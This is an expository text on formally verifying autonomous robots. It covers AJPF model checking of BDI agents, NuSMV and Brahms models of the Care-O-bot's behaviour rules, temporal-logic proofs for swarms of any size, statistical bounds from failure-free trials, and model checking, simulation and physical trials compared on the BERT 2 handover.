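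An engineer can use P and B together to describe a sensor failure. P(collision) means that a collision is coming, and B collision means that the agent believes one is coming. P(collision) ∧ ¬B collision therefore describes an aircraft that is about to hit something while its agent does not believe a collision is coming.

The operators are "shallow", meaning that each can contain only a single statement. An engineer cannot write that one agent believes that another agent believes something, or that an agent believes something will eventually happen. The language also has no way to write "for every square", so a property of a grid has to list the squares one by one.

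### What the agent never believes

This restriction affects the central safety claim. Dennis and colleagues replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, but they describe the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which would be written □¬B bad.

The two differ whenever the agent has no belief either way. Let "bad" mean that a thruster is broken, and suppose the agent has not yet received any report on the thruster. It does not believe that the thruster is broken, so ¬B bad is true, but it does not believe that the thruster is sound either, so B¬bad is false. As long as an agent's beliefs are consistent, □B¬bad implies □¬B bad, but not the reverse. (The programmer has to ensure consistency, because AIL's default test accepts every new belief.) A program that ignores all its sensors trivially satisfies □¬B bad, but to satisfy □B¬bad it would also have to believe that the thruster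 is sound.

AJPF can express only □¬B bad, because B accepts only a single statement and "not bad" is not one. When Dennis, Fisher and Webster later used AJPF to check a property of this kind, they wrote it as □¬B bad. An engineer who wants the stronger claim could add a separate belief, such as thruster_sound, and check □B thruster_sound. The proof would then depend on the program adding and removing that belief at the right times.

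Even for □¬B bad, "bad" must be chosen carefully. If a sensor can report it directly, the checker will try a run in which the sensor does so, and the property will fail. This failure doesn't show a fault in the agent, which should believe that a thruster is broken when its sensors report it. The property is useful when "bad" describes something that the agent would come to believe only through its own decisions, such as having left the search area too early.

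Fisher and colleagues propose a more ambitious principle: if an agent believes that achieving a goal will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends that goal. This comes closer to what people mean by not choosing danger, but it places "eventually" inside a belief, which AJPF's language does not allow. A developer could instead give the agent a simple belief such as unsafe(route) and check that it never holds this belief while intending to take the route. This would confirm that the agent avoids routes it believes are unsafe, but not that its rules for forming those beliefs are reliable.

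### Every combination of percepts

A search robot that received no information would never believe it had found someone, and a proof about it would be worthless, so the checker has to supply percepts. Engineers list the percepts that can reach the agent, then write a small Java environment that chooses at random which of them to deliver. In a normal simulation, Java picks one option at each random choice, whereas AJPF explores every option.

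Each time the environment sets k yes-or-no percepts, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations, so four percepts give 16 cases and ten give 1,024. In the tests by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, messages could arrive each time the agent took an action, so the checker had to consider every combination again at each action. The cases multiply, and with four percepts, five actions allow 16⁵, or 1,048,576, different histories. State matching reduces the work because many histories leave the system in the same state, and the checker continues from that state only once. The growth is still exponential, and engineers call this the state explosion problem.

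Such an environment is an over-approximation, because it allows every sequence of percepts that could really occur and many that could not. For example, the satellite's agent might receive reports that a thruster is using both fuel lines at once. If a safety property holds for all the allowed sequences, it holds for the real ones, provided that the engineers' list of percepts is complete. If the property fails, the engineers have to decide whether the counterexample could really happen. If it could not, they can state the missing fact as an assumption and check the property again.

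Exploring such a wide range of runs causes more problems for liveness properties. In one of these runs, the report the agent needs never arrives, so the agent waits forever. To prove that the agent eventually does its job, engineers usually have to assume something about what its sensors will eventually report.

They also have to decide when percepts may change. Dennis and colleagues count that decision as part of an abstract model of the world, but argue that people can state it openly.

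### The search robot on a three-by-three grid

Dennis and colleagues demonstrate the method with a robot that searches nine squares for one buried person. The robot starts with the goal of being able to leave. It picks an unchecked square and moves there. If its sensors report a human, it adds the belief "found" and sends the location to a second robot. If not, it records the square as empty and picks another. One rule lets it conclude that the whole area is empty once it believes every square is empty.

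The environment has a single percept, whether the robot sees a human, so each look has two outcomes. Nine independent looks would give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Far fewer can occur, because the robot stops searching when it sees someone. If it looks once in each square, in a fixed order, it either finds the person in one of the nine squares or finds nobody, so the search can end in ten ways.

AJPF proved the rule against leaving early automatically. Dennis and colleagues also used it to prove that the search is thorough:

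□¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares, it believes at some point that it is there. In the preprint, the version written out for nine squares mistakenly applies □ to the whole implication. This would require that whenever the robot does not see a human, every square is either the one it occupies or one it will visit later. The robot breaks that requirement as soon as it leaves its first square for good. The general formula printed just above correctly applies □ only to the condition.

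Both results concern only what the robot believes. To conclude that it really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about the world:

- **Sensors:** at every moment, the robot believes that it sees a human if and only if the human is in the same square.
- **Motors:** at every moment, the robot believes that it is in a square if and only if it is in that square.
- **Stationary human:** there is one square in which the human always remains.

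They use these and the thoroughness property to prove that the robot eventually finds the human, where "finds" means that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human.

Suppose the human is in square (1,2). If the robot at some moment believes that it sees a human, it has found the human, because its sensors are correct and the two must be in the same square. If the robot never believes this, then by the thoroughness property it believes at some moment that it is at (1,2). Its motors are correct, so it is there, and so is the human, who never leaves. The sensors must then make the robot believe that it sees a human, which is a contradiction, so the first case must hold. The same reasoning works for each of the other eight squares, and an online theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, proved the result for the whole grid automatically.

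If the human can move, the proof no longer holds. Suppose the robot checks (0,0), finds nobody and sets off for (0,1), while the human crawls from (0,1) to (0,0). The robot then visits all nine squares, sees nobody and leaves, even though its sensors and motors have worked perfectly. The thoroughness property guarantees that the robot will be in each square at some moment, but a moving human may never be in the same square at the same moment.

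Writing the assumptions as formulas also shows how demanding they are. The first half of the argument assumes that the sensors never raise a false alarm. The second half assumes that they never miss anyone, which could fail if a person is under thick rubble. The assumption about the motors is an idealisation even when nothing is broken, because the published program records that the robot is in the next square just before it tells the motors to go there. The theorem therefore holds only if the analysis treats updating the belief and moving as a single step.

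The second robot lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved that the searcher eventually sends a message if it believes it has found someone. They proved separately that the lifter eventually believes the person is free if it receives such a message. Together, these results imply that if every message arrives, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes the person is free. Checking the agents one at a time and combining the results by deduction kept each search smaller than a search of both together.

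That version of the lifter concludes that the human is free simply because it has moved some rubble. A more careful version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. It fails the same test because the sensors might never report this. AJPF could prove only that once this lifter believes a human is at some location, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. To recover the stronger result, Dennis and colleagues assume that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear. This assumption leaves out much of the difficulty of working in a collapsed building.

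### When the agent's beliefs are false

The robot that leaves the crawling human behind falsely believes that (0,0) is empty, but the proofs about its decisions still hold, as they did for the satellite with a faulty pressure sensor. One might object that such a guarantee is irrelevant, since people want robots to do no harm, not merely to believe they are doing none.

Fisher and colleagues reply that it matters whether a robot causes danger knowingly or by accident. They would judge the agent as we judge people, whose behaviour we call safe if they competently choose the safest option they can see. AJPF checks whether the agent chooses this way. Checking the accuracy of its beliefs is a separate task.

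The division helps engineers decide whether to repair the plans or the sensors. But rescuing someone from the rubble requires both to work, so a proof about the plans cannot replace evidence about the sensors. The comparison with people also overrates the agent in one respect. A competent rescuer knows that survivors may move and would doubt an old search, perhaps calling out or going back. The agent rechecks its beliefs only if a programmer has written plans for doing so, and neither of the properties proved about the search robot requires such plans.

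Dennis, Fisher and Webster took a step towards measuring the effect of unreliable sensors by connecting AJPF to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They added a Java class called Choice, in which a programmer lists the possible outcomes of an event and their probabilities. In an ordinary run, the class picks one outcome at random. AJPF instead explores all of them and attaches the probabilities to the corresponding steps. It then writes the resulting graph in PRISM's input language.

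One example is an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects an approaching aircraft 90% of the time. AJPF alone can prove that whenever the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually takes evasive action. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the agent evades when a collision is actually coming. The remaining failures occur because the radar misses the other aircraft, not because the agent makes a wrong decision.

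The researchers had put the figure of 0.9 into the model, so getting it back confirms that the export works but shows nothing new about the aircraft. The method would be more informative where several uncertain things combine. Their example was a robot that hands a table leg to a person and must judge from the person's gaze and hand position whether to let go. Engineers would want to know how likely the robot is to drop the leg, and the answer would be only as accurate as the probabilities measured for the sensors and for people's behaviour.

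### When the search takes too long

AJPF is slow, as its developers admit. In the 2012 paper, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues compared it with earlier work on the same problem, in which two robots collect and burn two pieces of rubbish on a five-by-five grid. The earlier researchers had translated the program into the input language of SPIN, a fast and widely used model checker, and had also tried JPF without the agent extensions.

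| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored about a fourteenth as many states as SPIN but took roughly 500 times as long, or more than a second per state. A single step in AJPF's graph can require JPF's virtual machine to execute a great many Java instructions. The comparison between the two Java tools is rough because JPF had changed in the meantime.

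Adding agents makes model checking harder. In auctions and in a protocol for sharing out tasks, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the researchers stopped at about half a dozen agents. The number of states also depends on the property being checked, and ranged from 79 to 294 for one system with three agents bidding for a task.

Exporting the graph to SPIN is the main remedy the group has tried. AJPF runs the program once, skips its own search for violations and writes out the graph for SPIN to check. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) states in its abstract that this improves efficiency. The journal version, *Two-stage agent program verification* (2018), states only that it "potentially improves" efficiency.

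For an agent that coordinates a group of satellites, checking one simple property took 11 minutes 20 seconds in AJPF and 11 minutes 21 seconds with the graph exported to SPIN. SPIN itself needed only four seconds. Nearly all the time went into running the Java program to build the graph, which is necessary either way.

The export saves time when engineers check several properties of the same program, because AJPF alone rebuilds the graph for each one. The researchers tried six properties, each more complicated than the last. AJPF took about 80 minutes in total for the first five and ran out of memory for its automaton on the sixth. Building a graph with all the statements needed for the sixth took 22 minutes, and SPIN's times for all six add up to 67 seconds. On those figures, building the graph once and checking all six properties would take a little over 23 minutes.

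SPIN's search for violations has also had decades of use, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that there is less assurance that AJPF's own search is correct. However, AJPF can stop exploring a path as soon as a property of the form "eventually p" comes true, and it loses this shortcut if it has to build a graph for general use. An engineer seeking certification might also have to show a regulator that both tools, and perhaps their combination, are trustworthy, which can be expensive.

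Other researchers have tried to avoid running the program in Java. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes an automated process that translates a single-agent program in GOAL, another BDI language, and checks it with PRISM or a similar tool, Storm. It also reports that none of the earlier methods it reviews, including AJPF, specifically deals with agents that have many goals, although a robot with a long list of jobs would be one.

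Engineers have kept AJPF usable by limiting how much it has to check. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies it only to the component that makes the robot's high-level decisions, a GWENDOLEN agent that chooses which location to inspect next. To check the guarantees that this component must give the rest of the robot, the engineers translate them into AJPF's property language. They use other methods for the remaining components.

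## Model checking the behaviour rules of home robots and swarms

Many robots have no BDI program for AJPF to run and instead choose what to do using a list of rules or a short algorithm. Engineers can still verify these choices by translating the rules or algorithm into a model for an ordinary model checker. Unlike program model checking, this does not check the code itself, but it lets engineers use faster tools.

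Dixon, Fisher and their colleagues tried this on the Care-O-bot, a "robot butler" that Fraunhofer IPA manufactures. The University of Hertfordshire keeps one in its Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house near Hatfield. The robot has an arm with a three-fingered gripper, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. More than 50 sensors around the house detect things like an open fridge door or a person on the sofa.

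### If-then rules with priorities

A database holds the robot's 31 default behaviours, each with preconditions and a sequence of actions. *The fridge door is open*, by Dixon, Webster and colleagues, describes the behaviour that gives the paper its title. It can start when the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and a flag shows that the robot has not yet told the person. The robot turns its lights yellow, drives to the living room, turns its lights white and announces that the fridge door is open. It then cancels its goals of going to the charger, the table or the sofa. The person can use the robot's screen to send it to the kitchen or tell it to wait. Finally, the robot sets the flag to true.

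The robot carries out only one behaviour at a time. If the preconditions of several hold, it picks the one with the highest priority, on a scale from 0 to 90. It normally finishes what it has started, but it abandons a behaviour marked interruptible when one with a higher priority becomes possible.

| Behaviour | Priority | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Check the doorbell | 80 | No |
| Answer the doorbell | 70 | No |
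| Report an open fridge door | 60 | No |
| Give the 5 p.m. medicine reminder | 50 | Yes |
| Go to the kitchen | 40 | Yes |
| Suggest watching television | 30 | Yes |

### Turning the rules into states

Dixon and colleagues translated the behaviours by hand into the input language of NuSMV, an open-source model checker. Each state of their model assigns a value to every variable. Some variables copy flags from the database, while others record the robot's location, the colour of its lights, the position of its tray and what the robot is saying. The variable `schedule` holds the behaviour the robot has selected, `execute` holds the behaviour in progress, and `execute_step` records how far that behaviour has got.

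The fridge alert, for example, begins in a state where the door is open, the flag is false and `schedule` is set to the alert. In the next state the lights are yellow, and in the one after that the robot is in the living room. Each change takes one step in the model, however long it takes the real robot. NuSMV checks the behaviours' preconditions in order of priority and selects the first behaviour whose precondition holds.

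The sensors for the television, the sofa, the fridge and the doorbell can change freely at every moment, so the model includes a run in which the doorbell never stops ringing. Because the model has no person in it, nothing links one sensor's readings to another's. Dixon and colleagues also simplified time by leaving out delays of a minute or less, including the fridge's 30-second delay, and by counting in 15-minute steps the hour that must pass before the robot suggests television. The resulting model has 130,593 reachable states.

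They checked seven properties on a desktop computer:

| Property | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the fridge is open and the robot has not told the person, it eventually goes to the living room and then announces it | False | 11.1 |
| 2. The same, provided that the robot has also scheduled the alert | True | 12.3 |
| 3. If the person selects "go to kitchen", the robot eventually reaches the kitchen | False | 7.7 |
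| 4. The same, provided that the robot also schedules the trip | False | 9.3 |
| 5. If the sofa is occupied, the television is on and an hour has passed, the robot eventually goes to the sofa and suggests watching together | False | 11.6 |
| 6. If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually rises and the robot then records this | True | 6.4 |
| 7. If the fridge alert becomes possible during a trip to the kitchen, and the tray is not moving, the trip stops at the next moment | True | 6.9 |

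In temporal logic, with shorter names for the variables, property 1 is:

□((fridge_open ∧ ¬alerted) ⇒ ◇(in_living_room ∧ ◇announce_fridge))

Property 4 fails because the robot may always have something more important to do, such as answering the door. It would also fail if the person shut the fridge before the robot was free, although nobody would then need the announcement. Property 2 holds because nothing can interrupt the alert once the robot has scheduled it, whereas other tasks can interrupt the trip to the kitchen.

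Dixon and colleagues correctly predicted all seven results from the priorities and interruption settings. Dixon later described such properties as a sanity check and said it would be better to test what people require of the robot. The team did find a small fault in the behaviours, a wrongly set flag, but by reading the rules rather than running the model checker. Writing a formal model forces someone to read every rule closely, so it can be worthwhile even when the automatic search finds nothing unexpected.

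### A medicine reminder and a doorbell

A model checker is more useful when it can distinguish a harmless delay from a task that never gets done. The following example uses the Care-O-bot's real priorities, but the published studies do not analyse the conflict it describes.

At 5 p.m. a flag shows that the medicine is due, and the robot sets off to remind the person. Before it can speak, a visitor rings the doorbell. Answering the door has priority 70 and the reminder only 50, so the robot abandons the reminder and goes to the door. If the reminder behaviour clears its flag only after the robot has spoken, the flag is still set when the robot has dealt with the visitor, and the reminder starts again. If it clears the flag as its first step, there is no record that the reminder is unfinished, and the person never hears about the medicine.

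An engineer might begin with the requirement □(medicine_due ⇒ ◇reminded). It fails for both versions of the behaviour, because the doorbell might ring forever. The engineer can rule out that run by adding an assumption:

◇□¬doorbell ⇒ □(medicine_due ⇒ ◇reminded)

This formula requires the reminder only in runs where the doorbell eventually stops ringing for good. If nothing else keeps interrupting the robot, the version that clears its flag last satisfies the formula. The other version still fails, and the counterexample would show the flag changing before the robot speaks. Dixon warns in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, a lecture on this work, that programmers need to take care when resetting flags in interruptible behaviours. The published rules for going to the kitchen do this safely by clearing the goal only after the robot has arrived.

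The priority table ranks an open fridge door (60) above the medicine reminder (50). NuSMV can confirm that the robot follows this order, but no model checker can determine whether the order is right, because that depends on what the person at home needs.

### Adding a simulated person

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) had already run a very similar check on the same rules in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*. They proved that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen when told to, and that it eventually suggests watching television when the conditions are right. The corresponding properties in the NuSMV study, 3 and 5, both failed.

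The difference lies mostly in what each model allows to happen around the robot. Webster and colleagues modelled the house, the robot, a clock and a person as separate agents in Brahms, a language that NASA has used to model astronauts working with robots. The simulated person could sit down to watch television, move to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. These choices were the only source of unpredictability, and the doorbell never rang. Only one of the robot's behaviours was possible at a time, so no other behaviour competed with the trip to the kitchen. The model also left out priorities and interruptions.

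Both verdicts are correct for their own models. The rules work when the robot has one job at a time, as in the Brahms model, but can fail when jobs compete, as in the NuSMV model. A claim such as "the robot always goes to the kitchen when told" is therefore incomplete unless it states what else may happen in the house.

The researchers used an existing program to translate the Brahms model into SPIN's input language. The translated model had between 652,573 and 746,497 states, depending on the property, and each check took 20 to 31 seconds. Dixon and colleagues attribute the smaller size of the NuSMV model to their direct translation, which avoided features of Brahms that the robot's rules do not need.

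Webster, Dixon and colleagues then made the simulated person more realistic in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015). One person had lived in the Robot House for about four days and 11 hours while its sensors recorded activities such as sleeping, preparing food and using the bathroom in a log of 569 entries. In one version of the model, the simulated person repeated the first 21 hours of this log exactly, because the full log produced more than the 255 symbolic names that SPIN allows. In another version, the person could choose freely from 26 activities.

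Real activities overlap, however. Someone may be sitting in the dining area, eating a meal and taking medicine at the same time. For the last version, the researchers identified all 133 combinations that occurred in the log and treated each as a single activity.

| Simulated person | States | Seconds per property |
|---|---|---|
| Six choices each hour | 302,160 to 576,317 | 9.7 to 18.0 |
| Exact replay of 21 hours | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3.3 to 8.4 |
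| 26 separate activities | 1,122,836 to 1,300,161 | 104 to 111 |
| 133 combined activities | 4,248,201 to 4,587,998 | 848 to 872 |

The researchers checked four properties on each version and found no errors. Two concerned orders to go to the kitchen and the sofa, and one concerned the suggestion to watch television. The order to go to the kitchen reads:

□(B_robot B_person go_to_kitchen ⇒ ◇B_robot in_kitchen)

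The formula places one agent's belief inside another's, which AJPF's property language does not allow. Here the translator stores the robot's belief about the person's belief as another yes-or-no variable. The researchers also assumed perfect sensors, so every agent believes whatever is true.

The fourth property was about the medicine:

□(B_clock time_is_5pm ⇒ ◇B_robot medicine_due)

The formula requires the robot only to believe that the medicine is due, so a robot that formed this belief and then stayed on its charger would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues make a stronger claim when they describe the result as showing that the robot will always remind the person at 5 p.m.

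Webster and colleagues argue that each version gives some assurance that the robot is safe for one person in the house, and that the four together give more. The wider range of activities makes the result less likely to depend on an artificially simple day. However, all four versions use the same translation of the robot's rules, so a mistake in that translation would affect them all. The added activities also come from one person's record of less than five days. The researchers call the four properties a small subset of the robot's requirements, sufficient for a proof of concept.

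### Whether the model matches the robot

All of these results depend on a translation into a model that may not behave like the robot. The NuSMV model differs from the robot in at least one way. When two behaviours have the same priority, the robot chooses between them at random, while the model always takes the one that comes first in its list.

The free sensors make the model an over-approximation of the real house, but fixing the order of ties removes runs that the robot could produce. If a behaviour causes trouble only when it wins a tie, the model checker might never examine that case. Dixon explains that representing ties properly would mean listing the subsets of equally ranked behaviours that might be possible together. Eight behaviours share priority 40, so there are 2⁸, or 256, subsets at that level alone. The three properties that NuSMV proved should not depend on ties, because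 they concern either behaviours that nothing can interrupt or an interruption by a higher-priority behaviour. An engineer would have to check whether other properties depend on them.

People can also make mistakes when they translate the rules by hand, and they have to repeat the work whenever the rules change. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that reads a robot's control rules and writes the NuSMV model automatically. It first converts the rules into an intermediate form, from which programmers could add translations for other model checkers. Because the program translates every rule the same way, it won't omit a precondition or miscopy a priority in just one rule.

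Automatic translation still needs some human judgement. Users set parameters, such as how finely to represent time, and sometimes have to resolve ambiguities in the rules. The translator's programmers also had to decide what the rules mean, including when the robot rereads its sensors and when an interruption takes effect. Dixon recalls that understanding this cycle took a lot of close work with the Hertfordshire team. Automatic translation removes many small, scattered mistakes, but if the programmers misunderstood the cycle, the translator would repeat that error in every model it produced.

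One way to look for a systematic mistake is to compare the model with a recording of the robot. Webster and colleagues suggest using the 21-hour replay for this. If a property held in the replay but the real robot had broken it during those hours, the model would need correcting. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since it would cover only one sequence of events.

Residents can also change the rules. The Care-O-bot's interface lets people teach it new behaviours by combining existing actions, but a new behaviour may block an old one or never run. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a check for such clashes. The check compares the new behaviour's preconditions and priority with those already in the database, without exploring the robot's possible runs, and asks the user to resolve possible conflicts.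 Participants found the teaching system significantly more helpful for understanding and resolving interference when it included the check, although their ratings of its general usability hardly changed. Their experience of programming robots made no noticeable difference. The check is much narrower than model checking, but people can use it without writing a formula.

### Swarms and the number of robots

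A robot swarm is a group of simple, often identical robots that cooperate without a central controller. Each robot follows a few rules based on what it can sense nearby. Engineers want to know what the whole swarm will do, but the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of robots.

Dixon and her colleagues applied verification to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. The robots use only information about which others are within wireless range. Suppose, for simplicity, that each robot occupies one square of a five-by-five grid and faces one of four directions. One robot has 100 possible states, three together have a million and four have 100 million. The modeller must also decide whether the robots all move at once, take turns or act in any order.

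For three robots, the requirement that each one repeatedly regains contact with the others could be written as:

□◇connected₁ ∧ □◇connected₂ ∧ □◇connected₃

A counterexample would show how a robot gets lost, which may be enough to reveal a fault in the algorithm. If the property holds, the result covers only three robots on this grid. Dixon asks how we can be sure that what is correct for n robots is still correct for n + 1.

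### Counting robots instead of naming them

When the robots are identical, the model can record how many are in each state instead of tracking each one. Dixon illustrates this with foraging robots that are each in one of five states: searching, grabbing, depositing, homing or resting. Tracking ten robots individually gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, while counting how many are in each state gives 1,001. For a hundred robots, counting gives about 4.6 million combinations, which a computer can still handle, while tracking them individually gives a 70-digit number.

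The saving is smaller in practice because the robots also have time limits. Two robots may both be "searching", but one that has just begun will behave differently from one that is about to give up. If each of the five states had four possible timer values, ten robots would have about 20 million possible counts instead of 1,001.

The model needs probabilities because a searching robot has only a certain chance of finding something at each step. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a study that used PRISM to check such a foraging swarm. This kind of model checker can calculate, for example, the probability that at least half of the swarm will be resting at a given time. It cannot establish that a particular robot will ever return to its base, because the model no longer represents individual robots. This kind of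 model also cannot easily represent robots crowded in one corner unless each location becomes a separate state.

Luckcuck and colleagues also report a model of the alpha algorithm. The model's developers estimated its probabilities and then compared it with simulations. The comparison can show that the estimates are reasonable for the simulated swarms, but each calculation still applies only to a particular number of robots.

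### Proofs for any number of robots

To cover every size of swarm at once, researchers turn from model checking to deduction. First-order temporal logic adds the symbol ∀ ("for all") to the temporal operators, so a formula can refer to every robot without listing them. The requirement that robots regain contact becomes:

□∀x(lost(x) ⇒ ◇connected(x))

Reconnection can be expressed as a formula: for any robot x, whenever x is lost, it eventually reconnects. A proof of this formula from a description of the algorithm would apply to any number of robots.

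Kourtis, Dixon, Fisher and Lisitsa used first-order temporal logic to verify leader/follower systems, in which one machine coordinates any number of identical followers. The following small example, which is an illustration and not one of theirs, shows why the number need not matter. Suppose that a leader can broadcast an order to stop, and that two statements describe the followers:

□(stop ⇒ ○∀x halted(x))

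□∀x(halted(x) ⇒ ○halted(x))

The first means that every follower has halted at the moment after the order. The second means that a follower that has halted at one moment is still halted at the next. The aim is to prove that after the order, every follower stays halted forever:

□(stop ⇒ ○□∀x halted(x))

The first statement implies that any given follower has halted at the moment after the order. The second implies that it is still halted one moment later, and again the moment after that. The induction axiom, which was used in the first example of deductive proof to show that a valve stays shut, then gives □halted for this follower. The argument doesn't depend on which follower was chosen, so it applies to all of them.

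Proofs like this use more expressive logics, which are harder to automate. No procedure can settle every question in unrestricted first-order temporal logic, so researchers work with restricted forms. Under a common restriction, a formula inside a temporal operator can refer to only one unspecified robot. This allows "this robot will eventually reconnect" but rules out "these two robots will eventually meet", although swarm behaviour often depends on pairs of robots. The proof above also gives no probability or time limit.

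Its first statement assumes that every follower receives the order. One of the main reasons for using swarms is that they can tolerate the failure of individual robots, yet a single follower with a broken radio makes that statement false. An engineer could restrict both statements to working followers. The proof would again hold for a swarm of any size, but the broken robot could keep moving.

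## What a proof establishes and what testing establishes

Model checking can show that every execution of a model satisfies a property under stated assumptions, for example that every robot in a swarm stops when ordered. Such a proof does not show how often the robots' radios fail, so engineers run real or simulated robots and count the failures. These tests show how many runs went wrong under particular conditions, and any statement about future use is an inference from that sample.

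When a robot hands a table leg to a person, a model checker can establish that, in its model, the robot never opens its gripper until three sensors report that the person is ready. A hundred trials can show how often the person ends up holding the leg. A robot that passes the model check could still drop the leg on the way, and one that does well in the trials could still have a rare fault in its rules for letting go.

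### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a robot fails at each attempt with an unknown probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

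A hundred clean trials therefore support a bound of about 3%. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 trials in total.

Even this bound depends on conditions that robot tests often fail to meet. The trials must be independent, and a simulator that starts from the same state with the same inputs only repeats one trial 30,000 times. The trials must resemble the robot's actual use, because the bound applies only to the mix of floors, lighting and people in the sample. The tests must also detect every failure.

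The failure rate must also stay the same. A worn gripper, a new resident or a software update can change it. After an update, the old trials tested a program that is no longer running. Engineers can still count those trials if they show that the update could not affect the behaviour in question, but that requires analysing the program.

This is especially a problem for a robot that reconfigures itself. If it changed its controller after every 1,000 operations, it would never collect more than 1,000 clean trials in one configuration. The bound would be 0.3%, thirty times too high for a target of 1 in 10,000. Engineers could pool the trials from all configurations, but only if future changes resembled past ones. A proof also stops applying when the program changes, but engineers can often rerun a model checker in minutes, whereas they have to start the trials over.

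### Choosing tests that reach new behaviour

More tests are of little use if they all exercise the same behaviour. Microchip designers therefore measure coverage, the extent to which their tests have explored a design. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) proposes applying this practice to robots that work directly with people.

Their system has a test generator that produces scenarios, a driver that runs them in a simulator, a checker that determines whether the robot met each requirement, and a coverage collector that records what the tests covered. The checker consists of small programs called assertion monitors. One monitor checks that the person's hand is more than 5 cm away when the robot begins to close its gripper. If the robot never closes its gripper, the monitor gives no verdict.

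The group tested the 212 Python statements that control a handover by BERT 2, a humanoid torso with two arms at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The simulator combines ROS with Gazebo, which models physical forces in three dimensions. It runs the robot's own control code, so nobody has to translate that code into a model. Each test begins as a list of actions for a simulated person, such as giving a voice command, waiting or looking at the object. The generator then fills in details such as how long the command lasts and where the person's head is.

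*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of generating these lists. In the first 100 tests, which were random, the simulated person never did everything needed to receive the object, so the tests never checked the requirement to release it. Another 100 tests forced the person to activate the robot but still never reached the release. The researchers then described the handover in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing, and used it to find runs in which particular events happen. Four tests derived from those runs triggered every monitor. In one of them, the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than 250 mm per second, the limit the researchers took from a safety standard for industrial robots.

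In two of the random tests, the robot closed its gripper when the person's hand was too close. This happened in neither of the other sets. Random generation has the advantage that it may produce behaviour that nobody thought to put in the model.

Tests can trigger every monitor without covering every situation, so the researchers also listed 33 combinations of a person's action and the robot's response. If the code is correct, 20 of these should be possible. Another 100 random tests reached seven of the 20, and tests aimed at the other 13 reached them all. But each combination can vary in timing, position and force, and a fault could depend on any of these.

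The group later used BDI agents to generate tests as well. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) reports that these agents produced realistic, human-like behaviour, were easier to specify than model-checked automata, and needed less computation. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) added reinforcement learning, with rewards for choosing tests that increased coverage.

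### Three ways to check one handover

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western, Dixon, Fisher, Eder and colleagues checked the BERT 2 handover by model checking, simulation and physical trials, then investigated every difference between the success rates.

The robot and a person are assembling a table. The person activates the robot, which picks up a leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls gently on it. Cameras track the person's head and hand, while sensors in the robot's fingers detect the pull. The robot should let go only if gaze, hand location and pressure all indicate that the person is ready. Webster and colleagues set the target for successful handovers at 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

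The formal model was about 300 lines of code for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Separate modules represented the person, the robot, the three sensors and a clock that counted in tenths of a second. The modelled person always paid attention and held the leg correctly. The researchers had no measurements, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time.

The physical trials involved ten volunteers, eight of whom had robotics experience. Each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then made ten attempts that counted. The result therefore applies only to people who know the robot and want the handover to succeed.

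| Stage | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM, first model | 99.9995% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Physical trials, 100 attempts | 88% |
| Simulation after adjustment, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM with measured sensor errors | 99.9995% |
| PRISM with one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| PRISM with dropped legs added | 88.2% |
| PRISM with a software crash added | 88.0% |

### How the disagreements changed the models

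The first simulations showed the leg slipping out of the robot's hand while the robot was grasping or carrying it. The PRISM model did not include this possibility. The first assertion monitor would have missed it too, because it began checking only after all three sensors had reported that the person was ready. The researchers rewrote the monitor to start when the robot grasps the leg. With the rewritten monitor, 20 of the 100 simulated handovers failed.

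The robot dropped the leg more often in simulation than in reality. In 100 physical trials of picking up and carrying the leg, the robot dropped it only three times. The researchers brought the simulated drop rate close to the real one by giving the simulated objects and joints more realistic physical properties.

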